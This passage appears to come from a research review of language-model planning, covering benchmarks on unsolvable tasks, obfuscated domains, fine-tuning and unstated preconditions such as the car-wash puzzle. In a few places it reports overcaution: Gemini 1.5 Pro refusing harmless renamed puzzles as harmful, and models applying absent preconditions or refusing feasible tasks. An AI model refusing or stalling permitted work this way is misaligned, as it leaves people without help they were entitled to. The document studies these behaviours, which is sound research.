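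Models find some kinds of impossibility much easier to recognise than others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, made ordinary tool-use requests impossible in four ways, with 100 cases of each, and measured how often models refused:

| Model | Contradictory requirements | Missing information | Necessary tool removed | Image not accessible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |
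| GPT-5 (2025) | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |

GPT-4o refused 53% of these requests on average but recognised only 16% of the unsolvable tasks in the formal domains. A contradiction is often visible in the request itself, but to see that the robot's grippers will never be free, a model has to track the effects of actions and rule out every possible plan. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Sun and colleagues used a language model as judge instead of a validator.

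o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks in 2024. By late 2025, some reasoning models were far better at recognising unsolvable cases of the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid and half of all arrangements are unsolvable. According to *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), GPT-5.1 at its low reasoning setting was right on 98% of unsolvable puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro on 97%. But they were right on only 29% and 44% of the solvable ones. A program that called every puzzle unsolvable would be right on all the unsolvable puzzles and none of the solvable ones, so a high detection rate means little without the score on solvable tasks.

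The most recent results show that a model can do well both at planning and at recognizing problems with no solution. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) tests planning under constraints in Bangla and includes unsolvable problems. GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) gave exactly the right answer 98.7% of the time. Turning reasoning on raised the share of plans Qwen3.5-27B (2026) got right from 19.5% to 76.9%, and cut the share of problems it wrongly gave up on from 41% to 2%. Qwen's mistake without reasoning was the reverse of GPT-4o's, so models without reasoning do not always err by attempting a plan when none exists.

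## What reasoning models changed

For two years after PlanBench appeared in 2022, language models improved on it only slowly with each new generation. By 2026, a language model could solve more new planning tasks than the winners of the latest International Planning Competition. Many of the best-known conclusions about whether language models can plan were published between those dates and describe models that their makers have since replaced.

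### o1 on PlanBench

The PlanBench team tests each new model on the same 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps, and on the same problems rewritten in the misleading vocabulary of Mystery Blocksworld. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1-preview and o1-mini within a week of their release in September 2024. The table gives scores for prompts without a worked example.

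| Model (2024) | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

On the ordinary problems, o1-mini did slightly worse than Llama 3.1 405B. On the Mystery problems it solved 115 and Llama solved 5, so reasoning helped most where models could not rely on familiar words. o1-preview still solved 37.3% when random strings replaced the names, whereas earlier models had solved none.

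o1-preview did worse on larger Blocksworld problems, solving 23.6% of 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. Its hidden reasoning also stopped getting longer beyond a certain problem size. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped it, which may have lowered the score.

o1-preview was tested on 100 solvable problems that had each been made unsolvable by adding a goal condition that contradicted the rest. It correctly called 27% of them unsolvable, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19%, and gave a full but useless plan for 54%. When names were replaced with random strings, it recognised only 16% of the unsolvable problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. With these names, it was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to call an unsolvable problem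 impossible as a solvable one.

The gains were expensive. Running 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o. o1-preview took about 40 seconds per ordinary problem, while the planner Fast Downward solved every problem in a quarter of a second on a personal computer. An ordinary model that proposed plans in a loop with a reliable checker had already reached 82% on some of the Blocksworld problems. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the o1 study, describes a case in which spending the same money on extra computing in other ways worked just as well. Part of o1's advantage therefore came from using more computation on each problem.

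### o1 on ACPBench

o1-preview averaged 87.3% on ACPBench's multiple-choice questions. Kokel and colleagues report GPT-4o's average as 78.4% in their text but about 75% in their results tables, so o1-preview's gain over GPT-4o was about 9 to 13 points.

The finding of no notable progress on yes/no questions depends on comparing o1-preview with whichever other model did best on each of the seven tasks. Those best scores average 87.0%, compared with 89.6% for o1-preview. GPT-4o alone averaged 82%, so o1-preview was a clear improvement over GPT-4o on yes/no questions too.

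On yes/no questions, GPT-4o's score also depended on the prompt. Without worked examples or a request to think step by step, it fell to 67%, while o1-preview scored 87%. A good prompt could therefore get GPT-4o to do much of the reasoning that o1-preview did without being asked. On multiple-choice questions, the prompt hardly changed GPT-4o's average, and o1-preview led by about 13 points either way.

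Reasoning models made larger but less even gains on the open-ended questions in ACPBench Hard. The model o1-preview scored 56% at naming a fact that must become true in every valid plan, compared with 29% for GPT-4o, the best non-reasoning model. GPT OSS 120B (August 2025) scored 68% at naming a fact that can never become true, compared with 37% for Mixtral 8x22B (2024). But on removing unnecessary steps from a plan, DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) led with 65%, and no reasoning model scored above 52%.

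### 360 new competition tasks

Corrêa and colleagues tested models on much harder tasks than PlanBench's. They took eight domains from the 2023 competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that models were unlikely to have seen the tasks in training. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps.

Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist with a reminder that every action must be applicable when its turn comes. VAL checked the plans. For comparison, the researchers gave three classical planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

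OpenAI's models improved suddenly between April and August 2025. GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version) solved no tasks and GPT-4.1 (April 2025) solved 20, but GPT-5 (August 2025) solved 205. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, unlike GPT-4.1, and Corrêa and colleagues think that training for reasoning probably explains the jump. The two models also differ in other ways, so comparing one model with reasoning on and off is a cleaner test. Turning reasoning on nearly quadrupled Qwen3.5-27B's score on BANGLAPLAN.

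DeepSeek R1 (2025) solved 157 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) 161, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) 233 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) 245. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, and LAMA, the usual baseline in this research, solved 204. The next table gives the results by domain. Its planner column shows the highest score among the three planners.

| Domain | Task | Best planner | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
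|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 31 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers | Collect and transmit samples and images | 34 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 15 |
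| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| **Total** | | **253** | **205** | **245** |

The language models did best in Spanner and Childsnack, where a plan mostly repeats a short pattern. The planners stayed far ahead in Rovers and solved every Miconic task, some of which have plans of over 1,400 steps. Gemini's overall lead over Scorpion Maidu is only 11 tasks, and the three planners together would have solved at least 253 tasks.

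The planners also needed far less computing power. They ran on a single processor core and typically finished a task within seconds, while DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy and time at several orders of magnitude.

### What a long plan implies

Some of the models' valid plans have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for a Miconic task. Such lengths leave little room for error. If a model's errors are independent and it never corrects them, the formula for exact lists, P = pⁿ, also applies to a plan of n steps. The reliability p that the model needs per step is then

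p = P^(1/n).

A model that completes 200-step plans half the time needs a per-step accuracy of 0.5^(1/200) ≈ 99.65%, or about one mistake in every 289 steps. For 1,000-step plans, the required accuracy is 99.93%. The 50% success rate is illustrative, because Corrêa and colleagues report the lengths of successful plans but not the success rate at each length.

A model that is 99.65% reliable at each step would complete a 1,729-step plan about once in 400 attempts if its errors were independent. GPT-5 may have been more reliable than that in Miconic, but the independence assumption also fits poorly there. A lift can serve passengers one at a time in four steps each: go to the passenger's floor, let the passenger in, go to the destination, and let the passenger out. With up to 470 passengers in a task, this routine could take 1,880 steps, but a model that has the routine right mainly has to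 keep track of which passenger is next. GPT-5 may well have worked this way, since 1,729 steps is more than LAMA needed for any Miconic task. LAMA solved them all in at most 1,438 steps.

Reasoning models can also notice an unmet precondition while thinking and change the plan before they answer. The 99.65% therefore applies to the steps of the finished plan, and a model's first guesses could be much worse.

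Per-step reliability can also fall as problems grow. o1-preview solved 97.8% of problems with plans of 2 to 16 steps, which implies an accuracy of 98.9% to 99.9% per step. It solved only 23.6% of those with plans of 20 to 40 steps, which implies 93% to 96% per step if its plans were close to the shortest length. The longer problems also had more blocks, so the model had to keep track of more facts at each step.

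### Do the models lack the basic skill?

Long valid plans are further evidence against ACPBench Hard's conclusion that models lack even the basic ability to identify possible actions. A model without that ability could not write a 200-step plan that passes VAL, because every step must be applicable. The low scores behind the conclusion are real, but differences between the two tests explain most of the conflict.

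They mostly cover different models. The strongest proprietary model that Kokel and colleagues tested was o1-preview, which was 17 months old when they revised the paper in February 2026. The newest models they tested, the open-weight GPT OSS pair, came out the same month as GPT-5.

DeepSeek R1, however, took both tests. It listed the applicable actions correctly in 5% of ACPBench Hard's questions, but it wrote valid plans for 157 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks. The two teams may have used different releases of R1, and Kokel and colleagues allowed it only 1,000 tokens per answer, while Corrêa and colleagues left the output limit at the provider's default. But a model that could not identify the applicable actions would not produce 157 valid plans at any output limit.

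Scoring explains much of the remaining difference between the plan and list results. With 477 clear blocks on the table and an empty hand, 477 actions are applicable. A plan can begin with any one useful block, but a list is correct only if it includes all 477 actions and no others. The low list scores show only that the models could not reliably name every applicable action, which is consistent with their producing valid plans.

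The prompts differed too. Corrêa and colleagues gave the models PDDL files, which state every precondition, while the main ACPBench Hard results come from English descriptions that leave some of them out. When Kokel and colleagues added the PDDL files to the English text for DeepSeek V3, its average over all eight tasks rose from 39% to 47%. With PDDL alone, the average was 44%. Adding PDDL to the English text also raised its score on choosing a next action that brings the goal closer, from 47% to 60%.

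The added information probably helped more than the notation, as it did with predicting effects. In PlanBench, where the English text already states all the rules, ordinary models did better with English than with PDDL. An eight-point gain is also too small to explain R1's results, although Kokel and colleagues made this comparison only with DeepSeek V3. They add that anyone with the PDDL files may be better off running a conventional planner.

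### What renaming tests

Obfuscation changes only the names in a domain. Let ρ be a renaming that gives every fact, action and object a distinct new name. Then pre(a) ⊆ s exactly when ρ(pre(a)) ⊆ ρ(s), so an action is applicable in a state if and only if the renamed action is applicable in the renamed state. Effects carry over in the same way, so a plan is valid exactly when its renamed version is valid, and the shortest plan has the same length. If a language model's score falls after the renaming, the original names were helping it.

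Familiar names may help because the model has seen plans for the same domain in training, or because the everyday meaning of "on top of" makes it easier to keep track of the blocks. Random strings are also harder to copy accurately, and misleading words can cause other problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the PlanBench team's Mystery problems on the grounds that a reply would be harmful, presumably because of actions such as "attack". A lower score after renaming shows that a model depends on names, but not why.

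To test whether unfamiliar words were GPT-4's only obstacle in Mystery Blocksworld, Valmeekam and colleagues gave it the dictionary for translating the problems back into ordinary Blocksworld. If they were, GPT-4 should have come close to its ordinary score of about 35%, but it scored 10%. GPT-4 may have been unable to translate and plan in the same answer, or the unfamiliar words may have kept interfering.

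A more gradual experiment appeared in October 2026. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave the same 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, an ordinary model from 2024, and replaced a growing share of the names of facts and actions with meaningless tokens:

| Names replaced | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 40 | 67.5% |
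| 25% | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| All | 16 of 40 | 40% |

With only 40 problems, the 95% intervals for the first and last rows are 52–80% and 26–55%. The overall fall is probably real, but the differences between neighbouring rows could easily be due to chance. Qwen never refused to answer. Its additional failures came from malformed actions, such as those using a name that does not exist in the domain, and from inapplicable actions.

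Debnath and colleagues drew their problems from an easy pool, in which no problem needed more than 10 steps and some goals already held at the start. This may explain why Qwen scored 40% with every name replaced, while no ordinary model in the 2024 PlanBench tests reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. The domain may also differ from the usual four-action version. In the paper's example, a single "stack" action moves a block from the table onto another block, although the hand starts empty.

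The next table compares Qwen's drop with the drops Corrêa and colleagues measured on their 360 tasks, where random strings replaced object names too.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with all names replaced | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-72B (2024), 40 easy problems | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 161 | 142 | 12% |
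| GPT-5 (2025) | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 | 6% |

Debnath and colleagues conclude that language models' dependence on vocabulary is the main open problem for systems that combine them with planners. But their recent study used an older model, and the dependence varies greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks after the renaming, and part of that drop could be luck because it had one attempt per task. In Transport, it solved four more tasks than before.

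Renaming affected Gemini more than the number of solved tasks shows. Gemini used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so meaningful names still substantially reduce the reasoning it needs.

### Recognising a renamed domain

A model might also solve renamed tasks by working out which familiar domain the new names conceal, then using strategies it learned in training. In that case, a high score would not show that it had reasoned from the stated rules.

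In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues worried that o1-preview might have learned the Mystery vocabulary, which had been public for two years, so they made a version with random strings. o1-preview's score fell from 52.8% to 37.3%, but the new prompts also used PDDL instead of English, so the fall cannot be attributed to the loss of a memorised vocabulary.

Corrêa and colleagues could look for recognition more directly, because Gemini's reasoning is visible. Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified a renamed domain from its structure, for example by noticing that a grid with objects to push must be Sokoban. It did so consistently in four of the eight domains and never in the other four:

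| Domain | Recognised | Ordinary names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | No | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | No | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | No | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | No | 45 | 44 |

Gemini lost seven tasks in the domains it recognised, falling from 104 to 97, and seven in the others, falling from 141 to 134. If recognition had protected its scores, Gemini should have lost far more tasks in the domains it did not recognise. This is good evidence that recognition is not the main reason for its success.

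Training may still have helped Gemini. It may have used familiar patterns without naming the domain, and newly generated tasks prevent a model from recalling a whole plan but not a general strategy. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch. Newly invented domains would be a stricter test. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote two, Hospital and LoadBalancing, but tested only ordinary models on them.

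### Training on preconditions and effects

Makers of reasoning models train them for many kinds of problem at once. Other researchers have trained mostly small models specifically on actions and states. The results show that a model with eight billion parameters can learn the individual skills, but it is less clear whether such a model can apply them in new domains or use them to write plans.

After Kokel and colleagues fine-tuned Granite-code 8B on ACPBench questions, its average multiple-choice score across all seven tasks, not just applicability, rose from 20% to 93% in the eight training domains and from 17% to 71% in the five unseen domains. The best general model's scores on each task average 83% in the unseen domains. The fine-tuned model did best without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

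Kokel and colleagues then tested the same model on writing plans. Its score rose from 24 to 44 on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, and from 14 to 15 on 285 Logistics problems. If these scores are counts of solved problems, as they appear to be, the share of Blocksworld problems solved rose only from 4% to 7%. Both domains were in the training set. So a model can answer over 90% of questions about single skills in familiar domains and still fail to combine those skills into a plan.

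Handa and colleagues report that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B raised its average score on ActionReasoningBench by about 34 points, putting it 4 points ahead of GPT-4o. Its lead came from the true/false questions. On open questions, it scored 61%, 56% and 48% after 1, 10 and 19 actions, while GPT-4o scored 60%, 57% and 57%. The training set left out examples longer than 4,096 tokens, which may be why the fine-tuned model fell behind on long sequences. The training and test questions also came from the same eight domains, so the model could have learned the rules of those domains rather than how to apply rules in general.

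Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, trained models to write plans. Their method has two phases:

1. The model studies correct and faulty plans with explanations. The faults include unmet preconditions, wrongly applied effects and missed goals.
2. The model writes its own plans, giving the state before and after every action. VAL checks each step, and the researchers use its verdicts to train the model further, for up to 15 rounds.

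In the second phase, each round adjusts the model twice, first to improve the individual steps and then to improve the finished plan. During the final test, the model gets no help from VAL. The table shows how Llama 3 8B (2024) did on 100 tasks per domain.

| Training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| Phase 1 only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Phase 2 only, with detailed feedback | 72% | 17% | 45% |
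| Both, told only whether each action was valid | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both, told what was wrong with it | 94% | 64% | 79% |

Detailed feedback, such as which precondition had failed, helped in all three domains, most in Mystery Blocksworld. Verma and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4, which improved from 35% to 91% in Blocksworld. The comparison suggests that models benefit from being told why an action is impossible, not just that it is.

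Verma and colleagues describe the test domains as unseen, but they base their claim that the method generalises on only three domains, two of which differ only in their names. If training included Mystery problems, the model had already seen the strange names before the test, and the 64% is little evidence of reasoning with unfamiliar words. A stronger test would train the model on some domains and hold back others with different rules, as ACPBench does.

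Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used formal domains to train models that judge reasoning instead of producing it. Such a judge, called a process reward model, gives a score to each step of an argument. Human labels for individual steps are expensive and sometimes wrong, but a planner can label actions automatically:

| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Not applicable, because a precondition fails | 0 |
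| Applicable, but makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Applicable, but forces a return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Applicable, but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

The scale separates impossible actions from merely unwise ones, which a simple verdict on the finished plan would not do. Pisano and Navigli produced almost a million labelled steps from 11 domains and added them to existing training data, most of it mathematical.

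Pisano and Navigli kept one domain, Rooms, out of training and asked the judges to find the first wrong step in each chain of actions, or to report that there was none. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (2025) found the wrong step in 9.5% of faulty chains and accepted every correct chain. Afterwards, it found 83% of the wrong steps and still accepted 99% of the correct chains. It improved only slightly on other subjects. Its average score rose from 28 to 32 out of 100 on questions from fields such as biology, physics and logic, and barely changed on mathematics. They did not use the judges to train a planner, so they did not test whether these rewards would reduce precondition violations in the plans a model writes.

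## Preconditions that nobody has stated

Every formal domain has a complete list of preconditions, even when the English version of a question leaves some of them out. People asking for everyday advice provide no such list. They rarely mention requirements that seem obvious, and they expect the listener to supply them.

### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a puzzle spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. The company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated attempts.

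The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. A small formal domain makes this unstated precondition visible:

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | at(person, home) | at(person, car-wash) | at(person, home) |
| drive | at(person, home), at(car, home) | at(person, car-wash), at(car, car-wash) | at(person, home), at(car, home) |
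| wash | at(person, car-wash), at(car, car-wash) | clean(car) | None |

Walking moves the person but leaves the car at home, so the car cannot be washed afterwards. Distance is not part of any precondition. It matters only when both walking and driving would achieve the goal, as they do on most short trips. A model trained on many discussions of short trips can therefore be expected to associate 50 metres with walking, but here that association leads it to choose an action that cannot achieve the goal.

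The question also leaves out where the car is. Most people assume it is at home with its owner, so a solver has to supply a fact about the starting state as well as a precondition.

### Distance against precondition

Li and colleagues measured how strongly the distance pulled on seven open-weight models. For each prompt they calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. A positive s means that the model favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near.

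If a model treated the car's presence as a precondition, its car-wash curve would be flat, with s negative at every distance and hardly changing from one to the next. None of the seven models had a flat curve. Each model's car-wash curve had nearly the same shape as its coffee-shop curve, only lower:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ.

The average shift δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. The models thus weighed the goal of washing the car against the distance, when that goal alone should have decided the answer. Qwen3-32B (2025), for example, switched from walking to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. At 10 metres its car-wash score was +4.9, which makes walking about 130 times as likely as driving.

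GPT-OSS-120B (2025) was the only model of the seven that favoured driving at 100 metres. It answered correctly because its initial bias towards walking was small, even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, and not because the precondition influenced it more. Its shift was −2.5, slightly smaller than Qwen3-32B's −2.9. On a wider set of questions where an object has to be present, it was right only 32% of the time.

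The researchers read these probabilities directly, without letting the models write any reasoning first. A model that reasons before answering might behave differently.

### Five kinds of unstated precondition

To measure how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which has 500 prompts. Each of its 142 main questions combines a cue that makes one choice tempting, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated precondition that rules that choice out. Fourteen models answered each question ten times in free-form text.

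| Kind of precondition | Example of a failure | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object must be at the destination | Walking to the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability: the means must be able to do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: the action must be possible in the present condition | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| Scope: the service must be on offer | Going to a petrol station for a tyre repair | 83.9% |
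| Procedure: an earlier step or time window must be met | Going to a shop that is closed | 81.7% |

Presence was the hardest kind of precondition for 12 of the 14 models. Scores ranged from 29% for Llama 4 Scout (2025) to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), with GPT-5.4 (2026) at 61%. These percentages appear to come from only 18 presence questions.

The cue may explain part of the difficulty. The benchmark pairs presence preconditions only with a short distance or a quick option, never with a low price, and distance was the hardest cue overall. In 19 scenarios, Li and colleagues varied the strength of the cue without changing the precondition, for example by placing the car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70% with the strong cue to 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one, so the models' answers again depended on the cue as well as the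 precondition.

### Right for the wrong reason

A model may answer such a question correctly because it accounts for the need to have the car at the car wash, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to any walk-or-drive question. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card can distinguish the two, since only a model that tracks the precondition will switch to recommending walking.

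HOB includes versions of its questions with the precondition removed, and average accuracy on them was 74%. But these versions also differed from the originals in length, by ten words on average, so a different answer may not have been caused by the missing precondition.

Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 question pairs in which a small edit removes the precondition. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged each version without seeing the other. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and that action differed between the two versions. In July 2026, ten models answered each question seven times, choosing between two options.

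Let p₁ be the probability that a model chooses the action that respects the precondition when the precondition applies, and p₀ the probability that it chooses the same action after the edit has removed the precondition. The paired score is

S = p₁ − p₀.

Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) answered "drive" at a rate of 1.00 with the precondition (p₁) and 0.18 without it (p₀), so its paired score was S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The human raters scored 0.87. A model that always answers "drive" has p₁ = p₀ = 1, so its paired score is 0, although it would get every ordinary car-wash question right. A model that always answers "walk" also scores 0.

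The last column of the table gives p₁ for the 16 pairs with a presence precondition. Paired scores may differ from the rounded figures by 0.01.

| Model | Precondition applies (p₁) | Precondition removed (p₀) | Paired score | Presence only (p₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
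| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | |

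Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the questions with a precondition and fourth on the paired score. It never missed a precondition, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the cautious action in both versions.

The amount by which ordinary accuracy flatters a model follows from the definitions. If paired accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions, then

p₁ − paired accuracy = ½ [p₀ − (1 − p₁)].

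Here p₀ is how often the model applies a precondition that is absent, and 1 − p₁ is how often it misses one that is present. For Claude Opus 4.6 the gap is ½ (0.18 − 0) = 0.09, which lowers its accuracy from 100% to 91%. All ten models applied absent preconditions more often than they missed present ones, so ordinary accuracy overstated their performance.

Li and colleagues report that nine of the ten models were less selective than people, but the evidence is weak for the leading models. The human score was calculated from the same ratings used to select the pairs, so people would probably do worse on pairs chosen in some other way. For each of the top four models, the 95% interval around the paired score also includes the human score.

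The paired score also gives the two mistakes equal weight, although their consequences can be very different. Someone who walks to the car wash cannot wash the car, while someone who drives there for a gift card still gets it and wastes a little fuel. In planning terms, a plan that misses a precondition cannot be executed, but a plan that includes an unnecessary one is often valid and just takes more effort than needed. Over-caution is more serious when it leads a model to refuse a task that it could have done.

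The researchers conclude that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem. That fits GPT-5.4, which chose correctly in only 47% of its answers to presence questions, but it fits four of the other models less well, because they were right at least 96% of the time. Those four may have scored higher because the question had been public for months by July 2026, and because choosing between two options is easier than giving open advice. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81% on HOB's presence questions, where it wrote its own answers.

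When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the precondition, such as that the couch was too heavy to carry, all ten models scored at least 95%. Llama 4 Scout improved the most, from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of the couch, made almost no difference. The weaker models therefore struggled mainly to supply these preconditions themselves, since they could apply them when stated.

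### Impossible requests among the numbers

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that each contain an impossible step. Unlike the car-wash question, which has one action that works, these requests have none, and the model has to say so. The impossible step is surrounded by an average of six numbers that make a calculation seem appropriate.

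In one request, a user asks how many trips a worker needs to move 300 kilograms of sand by hand, and what they cost in total, if each trip carries at most 8 kilograms and costs 8 yuan. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the only container is an open funnel, so the sand would drain out. In other requests, a customer wants to pay a supermarket with amusement-park tokens, or a student plans to study to raise a mark that the school has already published. A response passes only if it identifies the problem and does not then plan as if it did not exist.

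Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of requests. Eight of the 12 models avoided it in fewer than 30%. The next table shows selected results. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how often responses that recognised the problem early went ahead anyway.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed but complied | Complied after noticing early |
|---|---|---|---|
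| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 54.8% | 13.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 44.5% | 13.2% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 41.2% | 21.1% | 34% |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 27.1% | 44.0% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 23.9% | 42.4% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 14.4% | 33.2% | 70% |
| MiniMax M2.7 (2026) | 8.8% | 23.8% | 73% |

Wu and colleagues report much higher rates of compliance after noticing the problem, 86% for GLM-5.1 and 82% for Kimi K2, and call these two models the worst. But their calculation excludes every response in which the model noticed the problem and correctly declined. With those responses included, GLM-5.1 still complied more than half the time after noticing the problem, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 did so even more often.

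None of these rates carries over to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected the requests to cause failures. They rewrote each candidate request until a strong model failed on it, repeated the test five times, and kept the request only if the failure was stable. For the strong model, they rotated among Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which should have lowered these models' scores relative to the other eight tested. Claude Opus 4.7 also rewrote candidates and judged responses during construction, which could have affected its score in either direction, so small differences between models mean little.

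A model can do well on CORE-100 and poorly on SaliTrap. Claude Opus 4.6 got all of its CORE-100 answers right when a precondition applied, but avoided fewer than half of SaliTrap's traps. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best paired score in CORE-100 and came tenth of 12 in SaliTrap. CORE-100 always offers a workable option, whereas in SaliTrap the user asks for a number or a schedule and the model has to decline the task as set.

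Success rates fell as the number of figures in a request rose, and this held within each of the four kinds of trap. But Wu and colleagues did not add figures to otherwise identical requests, so the requests with more figures may also have been harder in other ways.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it. For four models, they took the cases where the model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the impossible step without the task or the numbers. The models then gave the right verdict in 90% to 97% of cases. The researchers conclude that salient details suppress knowledge the models have.

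The evidence for this conclusion is limited to cases in which the models had already mentioned the problem, so they could be expected to know about it. A stronger test would use the responses in which a model never raised any objection. These made up 60% of DeepSeek R1's responses, and it remains unclear whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge in them.

### Do better prompts help?

The first attempts at a remedy looked very successful. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) with six different sets of instructions, 20 times each, with the distance set at 100 metres:

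| Instructions | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus a four-part reasoning routine | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, routine and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |

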